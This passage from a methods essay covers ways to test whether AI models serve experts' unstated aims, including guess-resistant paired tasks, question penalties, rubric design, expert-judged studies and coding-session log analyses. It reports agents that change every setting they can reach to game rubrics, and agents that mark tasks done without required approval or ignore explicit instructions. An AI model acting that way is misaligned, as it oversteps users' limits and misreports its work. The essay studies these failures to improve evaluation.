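while one that uses it can reach [max u₁(x) + max u₂(x)] / 2. Here the two ceilings are 7 and 9. The gap between them is what the pair can measure. If both statisticians had given Z a 9, the gap would be zero and the pair would be useless, so the author of a pair should try hard to write a single answer that satisfies both experts before including it.

To make guessing less likely to succeed, the evaluator can set a pass mark and count a pair only when both answers pass. With a pass mark of 8, X passes for the first statistician, Y for the second and Z for neither. An assistant that guesses between X and Y passes half of the individual tasks on average. If it chooses X with probability p, it passes both tasks in a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. Over 40 pairs, it would pass at most ten on average, and would reach 20 less than one time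 in a thousand. This assumes that the assistant answers the two requests in separate sessions, so that one guess does not influence the other.

The test is fair only if the assistant can find out which aim the user has. *π-BENCH* usefully defines a hidden requirement as recoverable if the agent can infer it from earlier sessions or files, or learn it by asking. For the statisticians, the analysis plan could supply this evidence by listing hypotheses about the conditions in one folder and a planned analysis of individual differences in the other. The plan should not say "the user wants answer Y", because the test would then measure only whether the assistant follows instructions. To check a pair, the evaluator can give the request and one folder to statisticians who don't know the owner, and ask them which of the two aims the user has. If nine out of ten choose correctly, the context is sufficient,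 but five out of ten is no better than guessing, so the assistant couldn't be expected to infer the aim either.

Two further runs help show where a good score comes from. In the first, the evaluator swaps the parts of the folders that reveal the aims, and the assistant's answers should swap too. In the second, the evaluator removes the folders. An assistant that still sends the right answer to the right person must be using another clue, perhaps a small difference in wording between the two requests.

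Some aims aren't recorded in any file. The second statistician, for example, may have changed plans during a conversation over lunch. Such cases may be common among experts, but a matched-aims test can't fairly include them if the assistant isn't able to ask questions.

### Charging for questions

If the assistant is allowed to ask questions, it could ask the statistician just one, "Are you interested in the conditions, or in how participants differ?" That might be better than any guess. But an assistant that asks ten questions before every answer would also score well on fit, and experts would stop using it. *π-BENCH* gives the same credit for asking about a requirement as for finding it in a file, so its proactivity score doesn't penalize questions.

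*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) penalizes conversation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models decisions in which part of the situation is hidden, in this case the task the user has in mind. The Stanford group took fully specified tasks from online shopping, GDPval and Terminal-Bench (a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands) and made them vague. In one shopping task, the user wants a particular toy excavator but opens with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant talks to a simulated user and decides when to stop talking and start work. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, with the real task among 14 similar ones.

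With the vaguest openings, 14 models put the right task first in 22% of shopping conversations, 28% of GDPval conversations and 32% of Terminal-Bench conversations. Random choice would give 7%. GPT-5.4, which scored 83.0% on ordinary GDPval tasks, identified the right task in 22.1% of the vague versions, and it usually began work within about two turns. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, which probably lowered these figures, but the contrast is still large.

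Their reward for a conversation that ends at turn T is

reward = 1.5r − 0.02T, where r = 1 − (rank − 1)/14

and "rank" is the position of the right task in the assistant's final ranking. An assistant that puts it first after five turns earns 1.5 − 0.10 = 1.40. One that puts it third after two turns earns about 1.29 − 0.04 = 1.25. Each place in the ranking is worth 1.5/14, or about 0.107, so moving the right task up one place pays for roughly five more turns. That is a low price for a busy expert's attention.

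The reward also gives near misses a lot of credit. An assistant that ranks the right task second, and so starts work on the wrong one, loses only 0.107. On shopping, GPT-5.4 received an average reward of 0.71 while choosing the right product 12.9% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B received slightly less, 0.68, but was right 32.3% of the time. If the wrong product is worthless to the user, Qwen3.5-27B is much better. Partial credit suits training, where a model needs feedback on whether it is getting closer. For evaluation, the expert should set the value of each outcome.

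The statisticians' scores show how to set a penalty for questions that way. Suppose the assistant has no folder, and the two aims are equally likely. Its best single answer, Z, is worth 7 points. If it asks first, it can give the 9-point answer, so it should ask if the penalty is below 2 points. Now suppose a folder makes the first aim 90% likely. Giving X straight away is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4 points on average, so the assistant should ask only if the penalty is below 0.6. To set the penalty, the evaluator can time how long experts take to answer a question, and ask them how many minutes of work they would give up for a one-point better answer. If a point is worth ten minutes, a question that takes two minutes to answer has a penalty of 0.2 points, and the assistant should ask in both cases.

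The number of turns does not measure how good the questions were. Dai and colleagues had 50 people play the assistant for five products, with a more concrete opening request. The people chose the right product 48.0% of the time, against 36.9% for the best model, a gap not much larger than its margin of error. A more informative result is that the models' median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5% when they guessed from the people's conversations instead of their own. The models could draw the right conclusion from a good conversation, but their own questions had not led to such a conversation.

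A fixed penalty for each question is a simplification. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that share one person's attention, and shows that the best question to answer first depends on everything else in the queue. In its simulations, a policy that accounted for how tasks delay each other reduced losses by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can put a question to the user in its coding tool and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. Such a question should carry a smaller penalty than one that stops the work.

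Evaluators who can't agree on how much to penalize each question an assistant asks can report the trade-off instead. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that work alongside people, plots each method's accuracy against how often it asks questions, so readers can apply their own penalty.

### Lucky guesses and overreach

An assistant can meet a hidden requirement without having understood anything. It may save a report as a PDF because it always does, and the user happens to want a PDF. *π-BENCH* counts that as a requirement met unprompted. One of its experiments gives a rough idea of how much credit might come this way. When the evaluators removed the earlier sessions that some tasks depend on and ran the final task again, GPT-5.4's proactivity fell from 78.5% to 64.9%. The earlier sessions clearly helped, but most of the score remained without them. Some of that must come from asking questions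 and from sensible professional defaults, and some may be luck. Evaluators who report the score with and without the context let readers see how much of it the context explains.

Dai and colleagues separate luck from understanding by measuring the assistant's confidence. They call an answer "lucky correct" if the assistant chose the right task while spreading its confidence over many candidates, and "confidently wrong" if it settled firmly on the wrong one. The cut-off is the median across all conversations, so "confident" means only more confident than the median. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on the shopping tasks. Its accuracy rose from 15.2% to 23.6%, while the share of conversations that ended confidently wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%. Most of the change was that the model settled firmly on a wrong task less often, which accuracy alone would not show. This matters to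 an expert because an assistant that can detect its own uncertainty can ask what the expert wants.

Overreach is harder to catch, because an agent that changes every setting it can find will satisfy many hidden requirements and get full marks on a rubric that lists only things to do. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's rubrics can also list things the agent must avoid, such as deleting files that the user has marked as favourites, but an author can't foresee every unwanted action. A companion scenario in which the same action would be wrong is a stronger check. For the shared AirPods, the companion could be a user listening alone to music with both earbuds, for whom mono audio would spoil the recording. An agent that switches to mono by habit would fail this scenario even though it passed the first.

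The same thing happens in written answers when an assistant covers every possible aim at length. Answer Z got 7s because both statisticians marked it down for making them search for the right advice. They would have given it full marks under a rubric that only checked whether that advice appeared somewhere.

### Hidden tests that reject good answers

A hidden requirement can also be so narrow that good answers fail. OpenAI found many such cases in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark whose tasks come from the history of real software projects. The model writes code from a description of a change, and the code is graded by hidden tests. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of these tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Investigator agents, with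 a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those to be broken. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use it.

The auditors sorted the problems into four kinds. Some tests required implementation details that the prompt never mentioned, so working code failed. Some prompts omitted requirements that the tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably have inferred. Some tests checked too little, so incomplete work passed. And some prompts suggested the wrong behaviour. OpenAI attributes these problems to the fact that the original programmers had often settled the details in long discussions and wrote the tests to check one particular change.

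If a model passes 80.3% of a benchmark in which 30% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks it passed make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes would come from tests that check too little. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated detail or seen the original code in training. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so an evaluator can't correct for them by adding a fixed amount to the score.

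An unstated requirement is a defect in an ordinary coding benchmark, but a test for misread aims needs unstated requirements. Such a test can still use the auditors' distinction: they did not count a task as underspecified if a programmer could resolve the ambiguity by studying the nearby code and the project's conventions. *π-BENCH* has a similar idea of a recoverable requirement. An evaluator can apply it to each hidden criterion by identifying which file, earlier session or permitted question would have revealed that criterion.

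The criterion should also describe what the answer must achieve, and leave the method open. For the second statistician, "recommends a principal components analysis of the random effects" is too strict, because other methods can show how many random effects the data support. "Gives a workable way to find out how many random effects the data support" accepts any of these methods. To test a draft rubric, the evaluator can show the aim to six other statisticians, have each write an answer, and ask the task owner which answers are acceptable. If the owner accepts all six and the rubric fails two, an assistant that answered as well as these statisticians would score only about 67%. The evaluator should also score some known bad answers with the rubric, starting with the bare instruction to switch optimizers, because a rubric loose enough to pass every good answer may pass that one too.

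## Running studies in which experts judge answers to their own problems

The person who asked a question can judge whether an answer is useful, whereas a rubric can check only for what its author thought to include. Collecting these judgments is slow and expensive, and the results depend on who judges, whether they know where an answer came from, how much of the work they see and what kind of verdict they give.

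### Task owners and outside graders

Outside graders, like those in GDPval, are easier to recruit than task owners. Several can also judge the same answer, which shows how much they disagree, while a task usually has only one owner. But the owner may notice things nobody else would.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge an AI system's answers to questions about their own papers. One question was how a team had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The array's developer saw that the answer left out crucial information about the main test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array.

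Ten more scientists, all from NASA, then tried the system. Each chose three of their own papers, wrote twelve questions about them, and spent two hours reading the answers and commenting aloud. Without being prompted, eight pointed out an answer in which the system had misinterpreted the question. One had asked how diffractive optics are made and got a description of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, "but it's not the question that was asked." A grader who checked each sentence for truth would have passed most of that answer. An answer that misses the user's unstated aim is even harder to catch, because it does address the question as written.

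After commenting freely, the scientists worked through a 34-question checklist. At least five found fabricated citations with the checklist, though only one had noticed any beforehand. The checklist led only one scientist to report that the assistant had misunderstood their question. An evaluator interested in fit should therefore collect free comments first and keep any checklist short, since the scientists found this one tiring.

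The scientists also wanted different things. Some asked for full technical detail that others called verbose, and some liked the system to admit that it didn't know, which frustrated others. An outside grader would have had to guess what each scientist preferred.

However, these scientists did not really have a problem to solve, because they were asking about their own papers and already knew the answers. One wrote misleading questions to test the system. The system also ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small, old model, so its error rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

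### Blind or open grading

Developers' attitudes to AI-written code show why blinding matters. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey about open-source code changes that had passed automated checks. For every kind of change, respondents who were less willing to accept an AI-written version outnumbered those who were more willing. For refactors, which reorganize code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher. In another survey, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 practitioners were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes when they were unsure.

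Both surveys record what people say they would do, but some maintainers do act this way. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some had closed a pull request and given no reason except that it looked AI-generated.

If graders know the source of an answer, their verdicts will partly reflect what they think of AI. An evaluator comparing two assistants, or an assistant with a person, should therefore hide the source. Showing the source is better for predicting whether experts will adopt an assistant, because they will know what they are using and may have good reasons to care. For example, a software maintainer may need someone who can explain the code and repair it next year.

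Blinding is rarely perfect, since experts may recognise an assistant's style. The evaluator can ask them after each verdict to guess which assistant wrote the answer, then check whether verdicts differ when the guess was right.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Deciding whether to accept or reject an answer is close to what experts do at work, and it requires them to weigh the answer's faults against its merits. The research organisation METR used such decisions in a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from twelve open-source projects. A model's code passes the benchmark if it satisfies automated tests, and METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers would accept the code that passed.

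Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) had written for 95 issues. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or requested revisions. They also gave a reason for each rejection and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how far the change had got towards being acceptable.

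METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the changes, but not who or what had written each one. Because the code was in an old state, the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

METR counted a change as rejected if it failed the benchmark's tests. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing changes, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one of those issues.

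#### The human baseline

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a change is bad, and METR adjusted for this by dividing:

adjusted acceptance = acceptance of AI-written changes / acceptance of human-written changes.

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automated test score needs no adjustment, because all the human-written changes pass the tests. If the same model passes the tests on 70% of issues, the gap between the two scores is 36 percentage points before the adjustment and 20 after. Across the five models, the average gap was 34.9 points before and 24.2 after, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge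 roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The division assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. Let q be the share of a model's changes that are as good as the merged human ones, and f the rate at which maintainers accept the rest. Then

acceptance = 0.68q + f(1 − q), so q = (acceptance − f) / (0.68 − f).

METR's formula is the case where f is zero. If maintainers accept 10% of the worse changes, a model with 34% acceptance has a q of 0.24/0.58, or about 41%, so the adjusted score of 50% would be too high.

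The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on only 47 human-written changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score anywhere from about 42% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. The comparison also gave each model a single attempt, whereas people usually revise a change in response to reviews before a project merges it.

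Many of the rejected human changes were nearly acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way there, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. When METR counted any change rated above 80% as a pass, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. After adjustment, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. An evaluator who collects both a decision and a rating can check, as METR did, whether a result depends on how strict the graders were.

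#### How far the result extends

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, nobody can tell whether pytest has stricter standards or its maintainer was a stricter reviewer. Having at least two judges per project would help separate these explanations. METR ruled out one other source of error, since maintainers who saw several attempts at the same issue did not become noticeably harsher or more lenient.

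METR expects that better prompting, or a chance to respond to feedback, would fix many of the rejected changes, so it does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The study covered part of a single benchmark, with one way of running the agents, and much stronger models have come out since. METR found only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference mostly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at their release.

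The maintainers were responsible for the projects but weren't quite task owners. The issues were old and already resolved, and no maintainer was waiting for the code. The maintainers could judge whether a change suited the project, but perhaps not whether it served the person who had raised the issue.

### Why the expert rejected it

A rejected answer is not necessarily a misread aim. METR's maintainers chose from three main reasons, and each can cover different kinds of failure:

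| Reason for rejection | May be a misread aim | May be something else |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The change solves a narrower problem than the project has | The code contains a bug that the tests missed |
| Breaks other code | The model did not realise that users rely on the old behaviour | A careless edit to an unrelated file |
| Code quality | The code works today but defeats the purpose of the change | The code is long-winded or badly formatted |

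A task from *FrontierCode*, a later benchmark, shows how a fault in code quality can amount to misreading the user's aim. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to send every warning in a program through one new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest straight to the error stream. The program's output was the same either way, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the new place. The function was presumably meant to control all warnings from one place, and the model's code did not achieve that.

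After each rejection, the evaluator can ask the expert whether the answer did the wrong thing or did the right thing badly, and which line of the expert's sealed note it failed to meet. The evaluator should require a reply, because experts may not explain a rejection otherwise. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* found that maintainers closed most of the pull requests it covers without comment.

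Recording why experts reject answers can also show changes that don't appear in acceptance rates. METR found little improvement in acceptance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many more of the newer model's failures were due only to code quality, whereas the older model's code had more often failed the tests.

*FrontierCode* addresses the same question as METR's study, but with a benchmark. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and set the criteria for accepting a solution. They marked some criteria as blockers, which a solution must meet to score at all, and others as desirable. Automated graders apply these criteria, so the maintainers' judgment can be used to score any number of models. But maintainers don't judge each solution themselves, so the benchmark can miss objections they would think of only on seeing the code.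 On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score at launch, 13.4%. Cognition, the company that produced the benchmark, also makes a coding agent and keeps the tasks private.

Even when an expert accepts an answer, that doesn't show the answer met their aim. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to improve software performance. Only one in nine of these changes included a test of the performance it was meant to improve. A maintainer who merges one of the others may never find out whether the program got faster. An evaluator should therefore follow up on the next step recorded in the sealed note.

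### Rating correctness and helpfulness separately

Rating correctness and helpfulness separately can show whether an answer failed because it was wrong or because it was no help. An early study of this kind, *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), asked volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, to prove theorems with help from three OpenAI models. The volunteers used a platform called CheckMate to converse with a model, without knowing which one it was, and then rated each reply from 0 to 6 on both correctness and helpfulness. The study collected 261 exchanges.

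Ratings for correctness and helpfulness were closely correlated (0.83), but some replies scored higher on one than the other. One GPT-4 reply scored 2 for correctness, meaning it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness. It had the structure of a correct proof and named a theorem that the proof needed. Other replies were completely correct but scored only 3 for helpfulness, defined as unlikely to help or hurt. Some of these were far too long.

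The volunteers' later comments suggest that the assistant misread at least one aim. One volunteer asked for the definition of a B-algebra and received one that was probably more or less correct but did not fit the problem, because the website that supplied the theorem uses the term in an unusual way. Another asked for hints, got nothing useful, and settled for a full solution, which was more helpful but would leave a student nothing to work out.

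A correlation of 0.83 means that correctness ratings account for about 69% of the variation in helpfulness ratings (0.83 squared). The link is probably weaker for experts working on their own problems. These theorems were set exercises, and Collins and colleagues told anyone who could already solve one to rate helpfulness as if they were an undergraduate seeing it for the first time. A correct proof is what most undergraduates would need. The models also made many mistakes in 2023, so correctness varied widely. Once nearly every answer is correct, correctness can't explain much of the variation in helpfulness.

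Volunteers who doubted they could solve a problem sometimes rated a faulty proof as completely correct. The expert who posed a question is the right person to judge whether an answer fits their needs, but someone else may need to check its correctness when the question falls outside that expert's specialty.

### One answer or a working session

Judging a single answer is quick, and every assistant gets the same request. In a working session, the expert can reply, correct the assistant and ask again, as people do in practice. CheckMate's volunteers sent each model 3.4 messages on average, and their ratings tended to fall as a conversation went on. Some volunteers kept correcting a model that apologised and then repeated its mistake. A study of single answers would not have recorded any of this. But since experts can improve a poor answer by correcting the assistant, the evaluator also needs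 to measure how much effort that took.

The obvious way is to ask experts how much the assistant helped, but their impressions can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a randomized trial by METR. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The outcome was

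S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

adjusted for how long the developers had expected each task to take. Beforehand, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers' estimate implied about 80.

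The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. To estimate how much AI had helped, though, they had to judge how long the same work would have taken without it, which they never observed. An evaluator can ask about things the expert can observe, such as which parts of an answer they used and how long they spent correcting it. The developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said that the AI did not use important tacit knowledge about their projects.

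Saving time is only part of an AI tool's value. Some developers found working with AI less tiring, and might reasonably accept a slower method for that reason. The trial was also small and used tools from early 2025.

METR tried to update the result with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier about what they submitted.

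A study of fit can avoid much of this problem by assigning each task at random to one of two assistants, so that nobody has to work without AI. This design can't show whether either assistant is better than none. Experts may still keep some problems to themselves, so the evaluator should ask them to briefly log each one they decide not to submit.

### Using experts to check an automated grader

Working sessions are too slow to repeat for every new model. The UK's AI Security Institute runs studies in which one group works with an AI model and another has only the internet, sometimes for weeks. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink call these studies the gold standard for measuring helpfulness and describe a less resource-intensive substitute.

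In a long-form task, a model writes detailed instructions for a scientific project, such as genetically modifying a petunia. Experts write a rubric with scores from 0 to 10, where each score includes all the requirements of the lower scores. A model judge starts at the bottom of the rubric and stops at the first requirement the answer fails. It grades each answer ten times, and the median is the final score. An answer that scores 5 or more is "feasible", meaning that it has every essential component. Two experts then grade five randomly chosen feasible answers.

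On the petunia task, the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the answers they checked. The rubric required an answer to name one component specifically, but the model judge had often accepted a generic description. Taking the median of ten gradings reduces the effect of random errors, but it could not fix this problem, because a judge that applies a requirement too loosely will probably do so every time.

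The experts saw only answers that the judge had passed, so their check couldn't reveal good answers that the judge had failed. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can fail an answer that takes a valid approach the rubric doesn't list. The experts also followed the rubric instead of using their own discretion, so they checked whether the judge had applied it correctly but didn't test whether it describes what a working scientist would want. To test that, an evaluator could show task owners some passed and failed answers, without the rubric, and ask which they would use.

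### A costed example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two assistants, A and B, serves statisticians better. Twenty statisticians each bring eight live problems over about two months, which makes 160 tasks. For each task, the statistician writes the request and then the sealed note. They receive one answer from each assistant, in random order and with the assistants' names hidden. They accept or reject each answer based on the aim in the note, rate from 0 to 100% how close it came to that aim, give their main reason, and say which answer is better. They may then use whichever they like. A week later, they report what they did with it.

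Two of each statistician's tasks go through three extra steps. A colleague answers the same request, using the same files as the assistants, and the owner judges that answer along with the other two. An outside statistician who has the note judges both assistants' answers. A month later, the owner judges them again.

| Activity | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and a practice task | 20 statisticians | 60 | 20 |
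| Writing the sealed note | 160 notes | 6 | 16 |
| Owners judge the assistants' answers | 320 answers | 15 | 80 |
| Colleagues write answers | 40 answers | 60 | 40 |
| Owners judge the colleagues' answers | 40 answers | 15 | 10 |
| Owners judge the assistants' answers again | 80 answers | 15 | 20 |
| Outside statisticians judge the assistants' answers | 80 answers | 15 | 20 |
| Owners report back after a week | 160 reports | 6 | 16 |
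| **Total** | | | **222** |

Each task owner spends about eight hours on the study. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first trial, the experts' time costs $33,300, before recruitment and the evaluator's own work. At $50 an hour it would cost $11,100, but the statisticians might withhold more of their problems. Fifteen minutes per answer is plausible for short replies, since the NASA scientists got through twelve in two hours. If the answers were long reports that each took half an hour to judge, the experts' total time would rise from 222 hours to 352.

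The colleagues' answers show how often a competent person satisfies the owner. If owners accept 80% of those answers and 60% of A's, then A's acceptance rate is three quarters of the colleagues'. The repeated judgments show how often owners change their minds. METR's 68% probably combined changes of mind with differences between maintainers, so this design measures the two separately. The outside statisticians' verdicts show whether the evaluator could use cheaper graders next time, provided those graders have the note.

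The evaluator should also work out in advance how large a difference the study can detect. Suppose owners accept one assistant's answer and reject the other's on 30% of tasks, and that results from the same owner have a correlation of 0.1. The 160 tasks then carry as much information as 160 / (1 + 7 × 0.1), or about 94, independent ones. If the two assistants are about equally good, the margin of error on the difference between their acceptance rates is roughly

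1.96 × √(0.30 / 94) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. Forty statisticians with four tasks each would reduce this to about 10 points, for 20 more hours of training.

Neither version gives much information about any one statistician. Someone who accepts four of A's eight answers could have a long-run acceptance rate anywhere from about 22% to 78%. An evaluator who needs results for individuals should recruit fewer statisticians and collect many more tasks from each.

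## Finding misread aims in records of real use

An expert study like the one costed above produces a few hundred judgments. Records of ordinary use cover many thousands of conversations about real problems, including some in which users objected when an answer missed the point. Collecting these objections doesn't interrupt users, which is why Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in conversation logs instead of asking users. But the logs contain only what users typed, so they don't show when an expert fixes a poor answer without comment.

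### Extracting breakdowns from coding sessions

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents, from 1,639 software projects. The programmers had made the records public themselves, either by exporting their chats with a tool called SpecStory or by opting in to logging through another tool, Entire.io. Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the programmer corrected the agent or objected during the conversation. GPT-5.4 then did the work in three stages:

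1. **Extraction.** The model read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth turn may make sense only beside an instruction in the third. It wrote a short description of each breakdown, or episode, with quotations and turn numbers as evidence.
2. **Validation.** In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each description. It kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes, or 53.9%.
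3. **Labelling.** The model labelled what had gone wrong, the cause, the damage, and whether anyone had fixed the problem. One episode could have several labels for what had gone wrong.

The second pass removed so many episodes because the first often flagged faults that no programmer had mentioned. In 19.6% of the rejected episodes, the model had flagged the agent for misreading the programmer's intention, but the quotations contained no correction. In another 35.7%, it had flagged the agent for skipping work that the agent might have done outside the recorded chat. Some of the rejected flags about intention may have been real misreadings that the programmer tolerated, but nobody can distinguish those from the model's false positives by reading the log.

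Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. When Tang and colleagues removed the list of reasons for rejecting an episode from the validation instructions, the model kept 74% of episodes instead of 56% in that test, and 27 of 30 newly accepted ones were false. To look for missed episodes, annotators read 30 sessions and rated the coverage from 0 to 2. The average rating was 1.77, which doesn't mean that the method found 88% of the breakdowns. The labels are less reliable than the episodes themselves. The model matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time for what had gone wrong and 72% for the cause.

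### Misread intent and broken instructions

The misreadings of intent mentioned earlier, which occurred in 27% of episodes, were typically plausible readings of incomplete requests. One programmer, working on a page of trending memes, asked "could we paginate?" The agent made the page load more memes as the reader scrolled, and called this pagination. The programmer, who apparently expected numbered pages or a "next" button, then had to ask how to get to the next page. Another asked why one slide was in landscape. The agent assumed this was unwanted and changed the format, but the programmer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape.

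Agents broke an explicit constraint more often, in 38% of episodes. Some kept asking for confirmation after the programmer had told them not to, and others marked tasks as done without the required approval. These actions violate the request as written, so a grader can catch them by comparing the agent's work with the programmer's instructions. Misread aims are more likely to be among the 27%.

Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after an explicit correction from the programmer. The 91% is partly a result of how Tang and colleagues defined an episode. An episode entered the data only if the programmer objected, so a misreading that the agent caught first would usually be missing. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents almost never notice their own mistakes.

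All these percentages are shares of episodes or of resolutions, so they don't show how many sessions contained a misreading. Suppose that one of ten sessions has nine episodes, three of them misreadings. Another has one episode, a broken instruction, and the other eight have none. Misreadings make up 30% of the episodes but occur in only 10% of the sessions. In the real data, 27% of the 16,118 episodes is about 4,340, so misreadings occurred in at most 21% of sessions, and in fewer if any session had more than one.

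Similar shares can also hide large differences in frequency. Misread intent made up 28% of episodes in code editors and 24% in command-line tools, but editors had about 13 episodes per 100 programmer messages and command-line tools had only 5. That works out to roughly 3.7 misreadings per 100 messages in editors and 1.2 on the command line, a threefold difference. Evaluators should therefore report a rate per request, because the share also changes whenever other kinds of failure become more or less common.

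### Pushback and surviving code

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected the Entire.io sessions in *SWE-chat*. Tang and colleagues used the dataset's first release. By September 2026 it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions are included. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

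Baumann and colleagues found pushback after 46 of every 100 prompts, while Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 messages in command-line sessions, though over two-thirds of those sessions came from the same dataset. Neither figure is a rate of misread aims, and the two were counted differently. One long dispute can be a single episode but contain many instances of pushback, and Tang and colleagues discarded claims with weak evidence. Baumann and colleagues also count reports that the code doesn't work, and messages in which the user changes the requirements ("on second thought, skip the tests"). The small model they used to sort messages agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback 79% of the time.

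*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a definition closer to what an evaluator needs. It counts a message as pushback if the user corrects, rejects or interrupts the agent's work, or changes direction because of it. Giving the next step or supplying information the agent could not have had does not count. For example, the statistician would be supplying new information by writing "a reviewer has just asked us to drop these participants", but correcting the agent by writing "I wanted to know whether the data support the model".

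Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' code the programmers kept. Unlike the maintainers in METR's study, these programmers were choosing what to put into their own current work. The two measures are

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left after its own rewriting

where a commit is a saved set of changes to the project. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and later replaces 10 of them, and the programmer commits 60 of the remaining 90. The efficiency is 60% and the survival rate 67%. The real figures were close to this, at 59.4% and 65.4%.

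Discarded code is only a rough sign of poor fit, since a programmer may delete lines that were useful for testing an idea. Surviving code isn't a sure sign of good fit either. When agents wrote over 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of their lines survived, compared with 55.9% when programmers wrote more of it themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that programmers in the first group may have checked the code less. Efficiency rose from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% in September, but the number of projects more than tripled over the same period, so better agents may not fully explain the rise.

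The worst sessions may be missing, because a programmer who abandons all of the agent's work never commits the log. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If a share *a* of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a zero, the average across all sessions would be 73.2 × (1 − *a*), or 65.9 with 10% abandoned and 51.2 with 30%.

### Grading the first answer twice

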